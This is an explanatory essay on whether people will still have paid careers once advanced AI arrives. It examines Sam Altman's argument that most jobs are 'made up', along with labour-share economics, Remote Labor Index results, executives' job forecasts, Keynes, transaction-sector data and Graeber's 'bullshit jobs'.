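# Will People Still Have Careers After Advanced AI? The "Most Jobs Are Made Up" Argument and the Economics of Automation

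## Tasks, jobs, careers and the price of human work

Labour economists have long studied what happens to workers when machines take over part of their work. Advanced AI raises a stronger version of this question because its developers aim to build machines that could do most or all paid work. *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, a November 2026 article in Chicago Booth Review, gives earlier examples of the fear that machines will replace workers. In 1589 Queen Elizabeth I refused a patent for the first automated knitting machine because she worried it would reduce her subjects to beggars. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the worry "technological unemployment" in 1930, and in 1965 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate, expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. Simon's prediction did not come true, and neither did the collapse in employment that others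 expected.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the strong sense, is AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses a looser definition that requires only "most" of it, which would leave some work for people to sell. A popular reassurance is that people would find new work even under the strong definition, because most jobs are already "made up" and people can make up more. A farmer of the past, for example, would not have recognised a brand consultant's day as work.

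### What a radiologist sells

A task is one piece of work that a person or a machine could do, such as reading a scan. A job is a set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, look for abnormalities, check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, communicate the results and sign the report. Software can take over reading the scans while radiologists keep doing the other tasks.

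In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, predicted that a task would be automated and wrongly concluded that the job would go too. He told a Toronto conference that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He was not far wrong about the technology. According to Chicago Booth Review, the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US regulator. But radiology has a persistent shortage of staff, partly because the population is ageing.

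A career is a series of jobs over many years in which skill, pay or standing builds up. A radiologist spends years in training, then reads routine scans, then takes on the difficult ones and perhaps runs a department. This path depends on employers hiring beginners before they are very useful, and on the skills learned in one decade still being worth paying for in the next.

Labour demand is how much human work employers want to buy at a given wage. Software that reads scans can raise or lower it. If the number of scans stays fixed, a hospital needs fewer hours from its radiologists. But if cheaper reading leads doctors to order many more scans, and a person must still assess and sign off on each result, the hospital may need more hours than before.

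The labour share is the part of an economy's income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to the owners of capital such as buildings, machines and software. Total pay is the labour share multiplied by total income, so pay can rise even when the share falls. In a hypothetical economy with an income of 100, workers get 60. If automation triples income to 300 and halves the labour share to 30%, workers as a group get 90 and are better off. If income rises only to 150, the same 30% gives them 45, and they are worse off even though the economy has grown. Even the 90 could go to a small number of very well-paid people.

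### Four questions that the debate runs together

People who ask whether AI will "end work" may be asking any of four questions, which can have different answers: will anyone pay for human work, will the pay be enough to live on, will the work last long enough to be a career, and will it feel worth doing?

Whether anyone will pay for human work is the easiest test to pass, because at a low enough wage somebody usually will. People could therefore still have jobs that do not cover the rent. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges in a framework for US economic policy that people may keep their jobs while the pay, security and quality of the work erode. It therefore wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and the labour share as well as the unemployment rate. It also cites economic models in which output doubles and wages collapse.

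Decent pay is not enough to make a career either. A person could hold a series of well-paid jobs without building on what they had learned, if each skill lost its market value after a few years. Anthropic's framework groups its policy proposals by the severity of economic disruption, and in its scenarios careers suffer well before mass unemployment. In the mildest one, unemployment is an ordinary-looking 5%, but AI is already automating tasks in many occupations at once and lowering the value of skills that took years to acquire. At 10%, careers "end earlier than planned and begin later than expected". Anthropic uses these scenarios for planning and does not assign them probabilities, but they show how a labour market with a healthy headline unemployment rate could still be a bad place to start a career.

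Whether work feels worth doing has the least to do with money. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, distinguishes the need to provide for everyone from the need for meaning, purpose and agency. He thinks meaning matters more in the end, but that policy can do little about it directly except allow more time. He is optimistic that people could have deeply purposeful lives even if AI were better than everyone at everything. He may be right, but his view is compatible with hardly anyone having a career.

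### How able AI is now

How urgent this is depends on what AI can already do, and exam-style tests are a poor guide to what an employer or client would pay for. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer because it consists of work that people did for money. The team recruited 358 experienced freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past projects. After filtering these and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240, including game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

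An AI agent, a system that can use software and carry out many steps by itself, gets the client's brief and input files and has to return finished work. Three human evaluators compare each result with the professional's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

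In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. Its accepted work was worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Across the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables and missing or truncated parts in 35.7%. In one typical failure, an agent produced an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and simple data visualisation.

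Thirteen months later the best score was 41.3%, according to the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The model of that name, released in November 2026, achieved this score, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score has risen more than sixteenfold since the index appeared, and more than half of that rise came with this one model. The 2.5% figure is now too out of date to be evidence that AI cannot do real work.

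Mazeika and colleagues systematically excluded some kinds of work from the index. They left out projects that need contact with the client, such as tutoring, or a team, such as project management, along with physical work and anything whose results take time to show. They also went back to the freelancers for clarifications and missing materials, so every brief in the set is complete, whereas in many jobs a good part of the work is finding out what the client wants. The 41.3% automation rate therefore applies to self-contained projects, not to remote jobs as a whole. For about two in five of these projects, a client with a clear brief has no quality-based reason to prefer a person.

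Mazeika and colleagues define "autoflation" as the percentage by which the cost of a bundle of projects falls when the buyer uses the cheapest acceptable method for each one. Where no AI produces acceptable work, the human price stands. If three projects cost $100 each from a freelancer and an AI can do one of them for $10, the bundle costs $210 instead of $300, and autoflation is 30%. The freelancer can still offer to do that project, but only for about $10, unless the client wants a person for some other reason. The measure would not reveal a change in employment in that case, because the harm is entirely to the freelancer's pay.

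Mazeika and colleagues also argue that this kind of automation may not stop at today's jobs. When electronic calculators replaced human calculators, those workers could retrain for work that the machines could not do or learn. An AI that could do all current remote work, and had not merely learned the test, would probably have general skills much like a person's and could take up new kinds of work as they appeared. This is a conjecture about systems more capable than those of 2026, but anyone who takes reassurance from the idea that jobs are made up has to address it.

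AI is also improving quickly at physical tasks in simulation. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. But a simulation leaves out much of what a plumber deals with in an old house.

### The forecasts and who makes them

Amodei made the best-known forecast of large job losses. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. His wording has changed since then, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". By May he sounded milder. In *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg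 (2026) quotes him as saying that when AI takes over 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job", and that 10% expands to fill the working day and makes people about ten times as productive.

The arithmetic is right, but everyone stays employed only if buyers want ten times as much of the product. If a hospital has no more patients than before, it needs one radiologist instead of ten. At the same event, Amodei cautioned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could strain the economy in unfamiliar ways.

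In his June essay he took a harder line again, writing of "a decent possibility" that AI causes large and lasting job loss whatever anyone does to prevent it. He suggested that this may be intrinsic to a technology that replicates human cognition so broadly. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) was still reporting the five-year warning on 25 November. Views within his own company differ. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. The two statements are compatible, since one covers five years and the other covers one, but they leave very different impressions.

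Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, goes further than Amodei and sounds happier about it. *If Elon Musk is right and AI makes jobs extinct* (Robertson, 2026) discusses his claim that within ten years AI and robots will be able to do every job, mental or physical, much better than any person. Musk expects work to become optional. In *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*, Fore (2026) reports that in September 2026 Musk predicted a "universal high income" and doubted that money would matter at all. Fore adds that Musk has made similar predictions for years and kept pushing back the date. Musk does not explain who would pay the universal income or why they would keep paying it.

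Jensen Huang disagrees with both of them. He heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on, and in May 2026 he predicted that AI would create more jobs than it ends, according to TechRadar's *'AI creates jobs'*. Two months later, Fortune (2026) quoted him calling the story that AI destroys jobs "exactly backwards" and saying that AI automates tasks but "doesn’t necessarily eliminate jobs". His distinction is sound, and the example of the radiologists shows that a job can survive the loss of a task. But to show that there will be more jobs, Huang also needs an argument about demand. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has also attacked the job-loss forecasts, according to *AI's big messaging pivot* on the economics blog Noahpinion, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has moved in the same direction.

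All of these people sell AI or fund it. Huang's customers are the AI companies, Andreessen makes his living from startups, and Musk's pay package at Tesla includes a goal of delivering one million humanoid robots. We can't tell from their interests which way to correct their forecasts. A warning that AI will replace half of junior office staff also advertises AI to employers. A promise of more jobs helps an industry that voters have come to dislike, and Noahpinion suspects that some of the new optimism is public relations, though those who repeat it may come to believe it. Amodei at least admits that it is awkward to warn people about his own product. In the Axios interview he proposed that perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from each use of a model should go to the government for redistribution, and said this was obviously not in his economic interest.

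## The argument that most jobs are made up

The claim that most jobs are already made up appears in several wordings and has no clear author. In The Motte's *Culture War Roundup for the week of December 15, 2025* (2025), a forum thread, one poster asked whether we are "all going to work fake jobs". Someone on the discussion site Lemmy wrote that most of us work "far abstracted from human survival by many levels". The best-documented version comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has returned to the idea for years, usually using a farmer as his example.

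### Altman's farmer

In a September 2024 essay, "The Intelligence Age", quoted by Noahpinion, Altman wrote that he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", even if those things do not look like real jobs to us. He added that many of today's jobs would have looked like a waste of time to people a few hundred years ago, yet nobody now wishes to be a lamplighter. Fortune (2024) reversed this comparison, reporting it as a prediction that people in the future will look down on today's jobs.

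In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago who looks at what many of us do and concludes that we have "fake jobs". The farmer thinks we are playing games to entertain ourselves, since we have plenty of food and unimaginable luxuries. Altman hopes that the jobs of a thousand years from now will look "very fake" to us, and he has no doubt that the people doing them will find them important and satisfying.

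The farmer came up again four months later, when Rowan Cheung, who runs an AI newsletter, interviewed Altman at DevDay, OpenAI's conference for software developers. In the interview, published as *Sam Altman on Zero-Person AI Companies, Sora, AGI Breakthroughs, and more* (Cheung, 2025), Cheung described a farmer from fifty years ago who would not have believed that the internet could create a billion jobs. He thought AI might differ in a worrying way, because the internet's jobs came "out of kind of nothing", whereas AI may hit a billion knowledge workers before any new jobs appear. He asked Altman whether that worried him.

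Altman answered "Totally", though he said the point made him less worried in one way and more worried in another. He thought the farmer would look at his work and Cheung's and say "that's not real work". A farmer keeps people alive, while the two of them already have all the food they need, so the farmer would see their work as "playing a game to fill your time" and to feel important. Altman said his job feels real to him and that he is grateful for it. He said that if we could see the jobs of the future, we might think ours were less real than the farmer's but a lot more real than those. He admitted to short-term worries and said that the social contract might change a lot, especially if the transition is fast. But he was willing to bet on human drives, and said, "I think we'll find plenty of things to do."

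Altman therefore attributed the "not real work" judgement to an imaginary farmer, and it covers Altman's own job. He did not say that the jobs AI destroys were never real. Several headlines left out the farmer, though Landymore's *Sam Altman Says If Jobs Gets Wiped Out* quoted most of the exchange in the article. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT chief Sam Altman says AI could eliminate jobs that aren't 'real work'* described the remark as a sweeping claim about the jobs that vanish. Shein (2025), in *Sam Altman: Jobs in the Intelligence Era Are 'Not Real Work'*, also wrongly attributed to him Cheung's phrase about jobs coming out of nothing.

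Altman's promise was narrower than his critics and admirers tend to assume. He spoke of meaning and things to do, but he did not tell Cheung that anyone would pay people to do them, or that the pay would cover the rent.

### From "a new idle class" to "delighted to be wrong"

Altman's earlier writing is more open about pay. In *Technology and wealth inequality*, a blog post from January 2014, he already made the historical part of the argument, that steam engines and factories took people's jobs and people found other things to do. But he added that if society could not find a new kind of work for billions of people, it would face "a new idle class", and governments would probably have to give these people money. He estimated that a basic income of $15,000 a year for every American adult would cost about $3.5 trillion, a little over 20% of GDP, before any savings on existing benefits. He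 also made an exception for AI, writing, "If really great AI comes along, all bets are off".

In a February 2015 post, quoted in Slashdot's *The Software Revolution*, he expected people to find new things to do "to satisfy limitless human demand". In the next sentence he wrote that "we should stop pretending" that software by itself would be good for median wages. By 2021 he expected the price of many kinds of labour to fall toward zero once sufficiently powerful AI joined the workforce.

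These statements are easier to reconcile with the farmer than they look, because people can be busy and badly paid at the same time. For a while, Altman held both ideas. In *Three Observations*, his February 2025 essay, he promised "new ways to be useful to each other, and new ways to compete", but also warned that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and might need early intervention. That October, in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Cowen, 2025), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he put almost no probability on a world where nobody has any meaning because AI does everything, but a significant probability on the social contract having to change.

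Altman sounded gloomier in March 2026. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his remarks at an infrastructure conference. He said that capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this changes if it is hard "to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI. He did not think anyone knew what to do about it. A few months earlier he had called himself "not a long-term jobs doomer" while predicting a painful adjustment over the next few years.

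According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026), Altman later told a Sydney conference on 26 May that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong". *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (Small, 2026) explains that he changed his mind because he had let AI answer his email and his messages on Slack, an office chat service, and discovered how much he valued dealing with real people.

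One executive's inbox is weak evidence about the labour market. The forecast he took back was also about speed, and it covered a period when AI still could not do most white-collar work from start to finish. The economy's slow response to that kind of AI is some evidence about partial automation but very little about AGI.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Keynes approached the question behind Altman's farmer example from the other direction in his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren," asking what people would do once they had enough. He expected living standards in the advanced countries to rise four- to eightfold within a century if there were no major wars or large population increases. Getting enough to live on would then no longer be a problem, or nearly so. People would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, mainly because they would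 find it hard to give up the habit of working.

Keynes based the prediction on a distinction between absolute and relative needs. We feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever other people have. Relative needs are those we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above others. Keynes allowed that relative needs may be insatiable, but he thought people could satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and would then prefer to spend their energy on something other than earning.

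Keynes was right about growth but wrong about hours. American output per person is about seven times its 1930 level, despite a world war and a population that has nearly tripled. The full-time week, however, has only fallen from a little under fifty hours to a little over forty. If pay had kept pace with output, someone content with a 1930 income could earn it in about seven hours a week, but hardly anyone does this.

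Part of the explanation is that higher pay makes free time more expensive. A worker who takes a four-hour afternoon off gives up $20 at $5 an hour and $140 at $35 an hour, so a raise is a reason to work more as well as a reason to work less. Absolute needs also grew. No surgeon could do a reliable hip replacement in 1930, and people who want one now do not want it to impress the neighbours. Relative needs keep people working too. Families bid against each other for houses near good schools, and a family that cuts its hours while the others do not is likely to be outbid.

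The gains were also uneven. Over recent decades a typical worker's pay grew more slowly than average output, so fewer people could afford to stop work early. Weekly hours also don't count some of the leisure people took through longer schooling, holidays and retirement. Germans now work roughly a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans, so Keynes was less wrong about Germany than about the United States.

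This history supports Altman's argument. Keynes, one of the best economists of the century, underestimated how much people would go on wanting. But he was forecasting how much people would choose to work when employers still needed them, and he did not have to ask whether machines might do the new work too.

### The argument step by step

Altman has never set the argument out formally. Written as premises and a conclusion, it goes roughly like this:

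1. Most of today's jobs are not needed for anyone's survival.
2. People in the past could not have foreseen these jobs, and many would not have called them work.
3. The jobs exist anyway because people who had enough food and shelter wanted other things, and paid one another to provide them.
4. When AI can supply what people want today, they will want new things.
5. People, rather than machines, will do the work of supplying those new things.
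6. So people will still have paid work.

The claim that modern jobs aren't needed for survival is partly wrong, because it overlooks work that supports survival indirectly. Fewer than 2% of American workers farm, but their harvests depend on people who make fertiliser, repair refrigerated lorries and forecast the weather. A technician who tests a city's drinking water would baffle a medieval farmer, but probably keeps more people alive than the farmer did. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 reply to Altman, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the farmer would stay baffled. He thinks that once someone had explained modern jobs, the farmer would sort them into real and fake much as a farmer today would, and would see the unnecessary ones as luxuries, like the jobs at the king's court.

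Even if most jobs are unnecessary for survival, it does not follow that they are arbitrary or that nobody would miss them. Professional footballers play a game, and they earn a living because other people buy tickets. A job needs a buyer who values the result at least as much as the wage, so someone who calls themselves a brand consultant but finds no clients does not have a job. Calling jobs "made up" hides the need for a buyer and suggests that a society could create jobs just by deciding to have them.

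There is a way to create jobs by decision, and the poster on The Motte recommends it. The law could require every company above some revenue to employ a certain number of human auditors, or make a radiologist look at each X-ray for a set number of minutes. The poster's reason is that the fear of losing a job keeps people well behaved. A government could do this. It would be paying people an income on condition that they turn up, and voters would have to want that. This is a long way from Altman's picture, in which new work grows out of new wants. (David Graeber's complaint that many jobs seem pointless even to the people who do them is different again.)

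The farmer's surprise is evidence that people struggle to predict future jobs, so it is a good answer to anyone who argues that there will be no work because they can't imagine any. Altman used it that way in January 2025, when Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying "We always find new jobs" despite expecting each new technology to end them. But we would struggle to picture future jobs whether there were going to be many or none, and the farmer would have been just as surprised by a machine that drafts contracts.

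People will probably want new things, and Keynes's mistake is some of the best evidence for this. The weaker premise is that people will do the work of supplying them. In earlier transitions, new wants turned into human jobs almost automatically. A farm labourer who lost his place to a tractor could see, talk, use his hands and follow an instruction that nobody had written down, and no machine could do all of that. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz describe two earlier waves of automation, in which machines took over much of the physical labour and information technology later took over much of the standardised data processing. After both waves, there was still work that only people could do, which would not be true after AGI in the strong sense.

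Mowshowitz objects that, except in activities that do not count unless a human does them, "an AI does the new job too." The problem is worse because people need months or years to train for a new occupation, while a company can run as many copies of a capable AI as it has chips for.

In Altman's own favourite example of new work, a new want appeared and AI did nearly all of the work that met it. In September 2026 he told Axios, for *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026), about a man who had used one of OpenAI's models to write software for a tiny corner of an industry and sold it to 50 people for about $500 a month. Altman said nobody would have done this before, because hiring engineers to write the software would have cost millions. This is a real gain, and no engineer lost a job over it, but the man supplied only the idea and his knowledge of the customers. Axios was sceptical that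 this could become a common way to make a living, since most people are "doers, not dreamers".

AI may come up with the idea, too. Altman told Cowen that someday an AI will clearly be able to run OpenAI much better than he does. He told Cheung to expect the first billion-dollar company with no people in it within years. If AI can run OpenAI, it can presumably also find an underserved part of an industry.

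Altman does give one reason, separate from the farmer example, to think that people will keep some of the work. In *The Gentle Singularity* he writes that "we are hard-wired to care about other people" and do not care very much about machines, and he calls this a long-term advantage over AI. If he is right, some buyers will pay for a person even when the machine does the job better. He made a weaker claim to Cowen, saying that people may want a human doctor when the AI doctor is better, even if this is irrational, and that society may take much longer to get comfortable with the alternative. Such a preference could be permanent or could fade within a generation. Economists also argue that people might keep work because computing capacity is scarce, but Altman does not use that argument here. Either argument could support his conclusion, but without one of them, the history of made-up jobs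 gives no reason to expect that the next ones will go to people.

### Wants without a ceiling

Defenders of the argument can reply that human wants never run out. Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of technology books, quotes the investor Nick Hanauer: "We won't run out of work until we run out of problems." O'Reilly lists ageing populations, new diseases and the energy transition among the remaining problems. This reply fails as an answer to AGI because the machines could work on those problems too.

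A better version of the argument concerns people's wants for status, competition and company. These are close to Keynes's relative needs, and more output does not satisfy them. If everyone on a street wants the best garden, doubling everyone's income still leaves all but one of them disappointed. Some of these wants also seem to require a person. Computers have been beating the best chess players since 1997, but audiences still follow human champions. Mowshowitz points out that we want both players to be unplugged from any AI, or the game loses its meaning. A machine could never win a contest that is only open to people, and buyers who want human attention will not get it from a machine.

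This establishes that some paid human work would probably survive AGI. How much is less clear, because people can want status endlessly without wanting anyone's labour. A rich person competing for status can buy a beachfront house or an old painting, and the money goes to whoever owned it. Altman himself writes in *Three Observations* that the prices of luxury goods and of limited resources like land may rise dramatically while most other things get cheap. Contests have a different problem, because a few people at the top earn nearly all of the money, and most chess players pay to play.

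Made-up jobs also depend on customers having money to spend. In a town where residents paid one another for lessons, haircuts and tennis coaching, but bought their food and electricity from automated companies owned by people elsewhere, money would leave with every grocery bill. It would come back only if the owners wanted something the residents sold, or if a government taxed the owners and passed the money on. The residents could run out of money even if they had unlimited wants and plenty of talent for satisfying each other's.

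### Whether the reassurance is public relations

Some critics think it is a mistake to examine Altman's reasoning, because he is selling something. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, called his 2024 essay an investor pitch written as a philosophical essay. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says many of his statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than serious attempts to think about the future.

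The timing gives some support to people who suspect a commercial motive. When Altman said in May 2026 that he was delighted, OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at $1 trillion, according to Small. In the same week, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports. Noahpinion mentions a theory that OpenAI, which Anthropic had recently overtaken in revenue, saw a chance to present itself as the friendlier company. OpenAI has also become quieter about AGI, the goal that frightens people. Its 2018 statement of principles mentioned AGI 12 times, and the 2026 one mentions it twice.

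Part of the charge doesn't fit the dates. Altman wrote about steam engines and new kinds of jobs in 2014, and about limitless human demand in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed. He ran Y Combinator at the time, which invests in startups, so he was hardly neutral about technology. But he was not defending an AI company, and he put the reassurance next to a blunt warning about wages. Noahpinion calls the later shift more evolution than revolution.

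The charge that Altman is selective in what he emphasises is easier to defend. He tends to use the farmer example without his warning about median wages, and he has dropped the line about all bets being off, although OpenAI is now trying to build "really great AI". He does still talk about labour's weakening position, as he did in March 2026 at a conference of infrastructure investors.

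## Jobs that exist because of other jobs

Many of the jobs that would puzzle Altman's farmer exist to serve somebody else's work. To supply bakeries with flour, for example, a farmer grows the grain, a miller grinds it, and a lorry driver delivers it. A dispatcher at the haulage firm decides which lorry goes where, using routing software that a few programmers are employed to maintain. The haulage firm pays another company to run its payroll, and that company pays a compliance adviser to tell it when the tax rules change.

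The farmer would immediately understand what the miller and the driver do, but would probably stop following the chain of jobs around the software. The adviser does help to feed people, though she might hesitate if asked how. If the payroll company keeps getting the tax wrong, the haulier pays fines, drivers leave because their wages are wrong, and flour sits at the mill.

Economists call this derived demand, meaning that employers want work for the sake of some other product. Bakeries pay for haulage because they want flour, and the haulier pays a dispatcher to send the lorries to the right places. The adviser's job therefore depends on other people's choices. Customers have to want bread, the haulier has to employ drivers and prefer not to do its own payroll, and legislators have to keep changing the tax rules. If any of these stops being true, she may lose her job, however good she is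 at it.

### How large the upper layers are

No statistical agency counts layers, but the economists Wallis and North measured something close in *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970* (1986). They divided work into transformation, which turns inputs into a product, and transaction, which arranges exchanges. When someone sells a new house, the building work is transformation, while the estate agent, the lawyer and the advertising are transaction costs. Wallis and North count a cost as a transaction cost if the seller would not have to pay it when selling the house to himself.

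Wallis and North apply the same test inside a firm. In their simplest picture, Henry Ford buys cars from the people who make them, and the pay of foremen, inspectors, clerks and managers is the cost of arranging and checking the deal. They added up the resources used by finance, insurance, property, and the wholesale and retail trades, the pay of people in transaction occupations in all other industries, and part of government spending. The total rose from 26% of US output in 1870 to 55% in 1970. A narrower count, which leaves out most military spending except pay, rises from 24% to 47%. They think the early figures are too high, so the real increase was probably steeper.

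Transaction occupations employed 15% of American workers in 1900 and 38% in 1970. The number of clerks rose from under 0.9 million to 14.2 million. Much of this growth was in industries that made things. As machines took over work on the shop floor, the share of manufacturing workers in transaction jobs rose from about one in eight in 1910 to three in ten in 1970.

The figures fit the idea of layers only loosely. Wallis and North leave out transport because moving a couch into somebody's living room changes the product, so the lorry driver counts as a producer of delivered flour, while the dispatcher probably doesn't. Some of the growth also comes from work that people once did for themselves without pay. Wallis and North are firm that none of the work they count is unproductive. People who trade with neighbours can rely on knowing them, but people in cities trade with strangers and have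 to pay for contracts, inspections and enforcement. Large factories also need somebody to organise a steady flow of materials and sell what comes out, so on this account the clerks helped to make mass production possible.

Their series stops in 1970, and later figures cover only part of what it measured. The economist Thomas Philippon estimates that the cost of finance in the United States rose from 5% of GDP in 1980 to almost 9% in 2010. It had been as high as 6% in 1930 and then shrank to under 4% by 1950, so this layer does not simply grow as a country gets richer. Advisor Perspectives (2026) describes a plateau since 2010 and attributes it partly to cheaper products. Passive funds, which follow a market index instead of paying managers to pick shares, held less than 20% of US fund assets in 2006 and now hold 54%. Adair Turner, who used to chair Britain's financial regulator, wrote in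 a 2018 essay that finance and business services together had grown from 15% to 18% of US jobs in twenty years.

### Layers on the product and layers on the people

Suppose the haulage firm replaces its 100 drivers with self-driving lorries. The flour still needs insurance, a salesperson still has to find bakeries to buy it, and an inspector still has to check it for weevils. The lorries still need routes, and the dispatcher may get busier if cheaper haulage brings in more orders. These jobs all depend on the product, so they can remain after the workers who made or moved it have been replaced.

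The firm also employs six supervisors, two personnel staff and a canteen cook. Self-driving software cannot do their jobs, but they lose them anyway because the firm no longer has any drivers to supervise, manage or feed. The firm therefore cuts 109 jobs, while a forecast that counted only the jobs the software could do would have predicted 100. The payroll company loses its fee for each of the 109, and the adviser's client becomes a little poorer.

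It is hard to tell from the statistics how common these people-dependent jobs are. Foremen and personnel specialists are the clearest cases in Wallis and North's lists, and in 1970 they made up 1.9 million of the 30 million transaction workers, or about 6%. The true share must have been higher, because many of the 6.5 million managers spent their days managing people and many clerks kept records about employees. The census did not separate those clerks from the ones who kept records about goods.

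Jobs attached to the product have been safer so far, and they explain why industries that look automated still pay so many people. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch, said that in a sense "nothing has yet been completely automated". His evidence is the capital share, the part of a product's price that does not go to labour, counting every supplier as well as the final factory.

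Suppose a factory sells a device for $500 after buying $300 of parts and services, and pays $40 of the remaining $200 in wages. Labour gets 20% of the value added at the factory. But if $210 of the $300 went on wages at the suppliers and at their suppliers in turn, labour gets $250 of the full $500, or half.

Trammell said that the capital share of US computer and electronic products, measured in this way, has stayed at around 50%. He gave the figure in conversation, so it should be treated as approximate. It is still striking for an industry with so many machines, because it means that roughly half of what buyers pay goes to wages.

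The same figure shows how much is left to lose. Trammell expects that for at least some goods, machines will eventually do every step in the chain, including making the machines, and the capital share will reach 100%. He calls this a qualitative shift, and it would be one, because when a machine replaced a worker at one step in the past, other people still had to design, sell and repair it.

The IC2 Institute's *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?* describes modern work as "layers upon layers of tools" with people at the top. When calculators took over the arithmetic, for example, office workers moved up to building spreadsheets. The essay accepts that AGI would break this pattern, because AI could do the work at every layer better than a person could. It still predicts that people will find work, but for a separate reason, which is that AI's time would be worth more elsewhere. The bread chain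 has the same weakness. An insurer still has to cover the flour, but an AI can write the policy. The compliance adviser's job is to read and explain rules, which current AI already does fairly well.

### Graeber's pointless jobs

The anthropologist David Graeber thought that many of the layers had no purpose at all. In a 2013 essay and then in his book *Bullshit Jobs* (2018), he described paid work so "completely pointless, unnecessary, or pernicious" that even the employee can't justify it, though the employee has to pretend otherwise. Altman offers made-up jobs as a comfort, but Graeber was complaining when he wrote that it was "as if someone were out there making up pointless jobs" to keep everyone working.

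In the New York Times article *Will A.I. Kill Meaningless Jobs?*, Emma Goldberg describes some of his categories. Flunkies make important people look more important. Goons have jobs only because a rival company hired goons first. Box tickers are harder to define, but her example is Brad Wang, a software engineer who spent 15 months at Google on a project that his superiors knew would never launch. As far as he could tell, it existed to get his bosses promoted.

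Graeber thought automation had made Keynes's short working week possible, but that society had filled the spare hours with invented work. The magazine Compact calls such jobs "a response to automation", even though they would be easy to automate. If Graeber was right, a century of new jobs is poor evidence that people keep finding useful things to do for each other. It would show only that institutions can find reasons to keep people employed. But the long working week does not prove his case, because it has other explanations, such as that an afternoon off costs more in lost pay as wages rise.

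His theory also has to explain why a profit-seeking firm would pay for a job that does nothing instead of cutting it. Compact notes that people usually expect make-work from stagnant state-run economies. In *Value creation, bullshit jobs and the future of work*, a May 2026 blog post, the marketing writer Seth Godin argues that employers create a job when someone with the authority to hire decides that it is worth more than the wage. The value may be hard to measure, or it may be status for the boss, but he says somebody gets it, so over time "there are no pointless jobs".

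Godin is right that the job has a point for somebody, but that is nearly true by definition, and it ignores whose money the boss is spending. Graeber was asking whether the job had a point for anybody else. In a large company, the person who hires is seldom the person who ultimately pays. A manager who hires an assistant to look important gains status at the shareholders' expense.

### Zero-sum work

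Turner thinks Graeber's emphasis on demotivated workers misses the larger problem. He describes a talented fundraiser who believes in her charity and wins it a bigger share of donations. She will probably feel she has done good, but if all the money came from another charity with an equally devoted fundraiser, together they have achieved nothing. Turner calls such work zero-sum. His examples include cyber criminals and the experts who fight them, opposing lawyers, much financial trading, tax accountants and the officials they try to outwit, and advertising that takes sales from one brand and gives them to another. He even includes teachers, insofar as they help their own students get higher grades than other teachers' students.

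Wallis and North describe a small example of this, even though they defend the transaction sector as a whole. An owner paints a house before selling it, partly to make its faults harder to see. The buyer then has to spend more to find out the house's real condition, so the two of them together are worse off even though each is behaving sensibly.

Turner admits that nobody can measure zero-sum work well, since many jobs mix it with useful work. He cites estimates that management and administration account for 17.6% of US jobs and 30% of all pay, but says only that this work is likely to involve significant zero-sum activity, so the figures are a rough upper limit rather than an estimate of zero-sum work. He expects zero-sum work's share to grow as basic goods get cheaper, and thinks it might eventually make up almost all human work. He also expects incomes to be very unequal, with a small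 number of lawyers, traders and brand creators earning enormous amounts.

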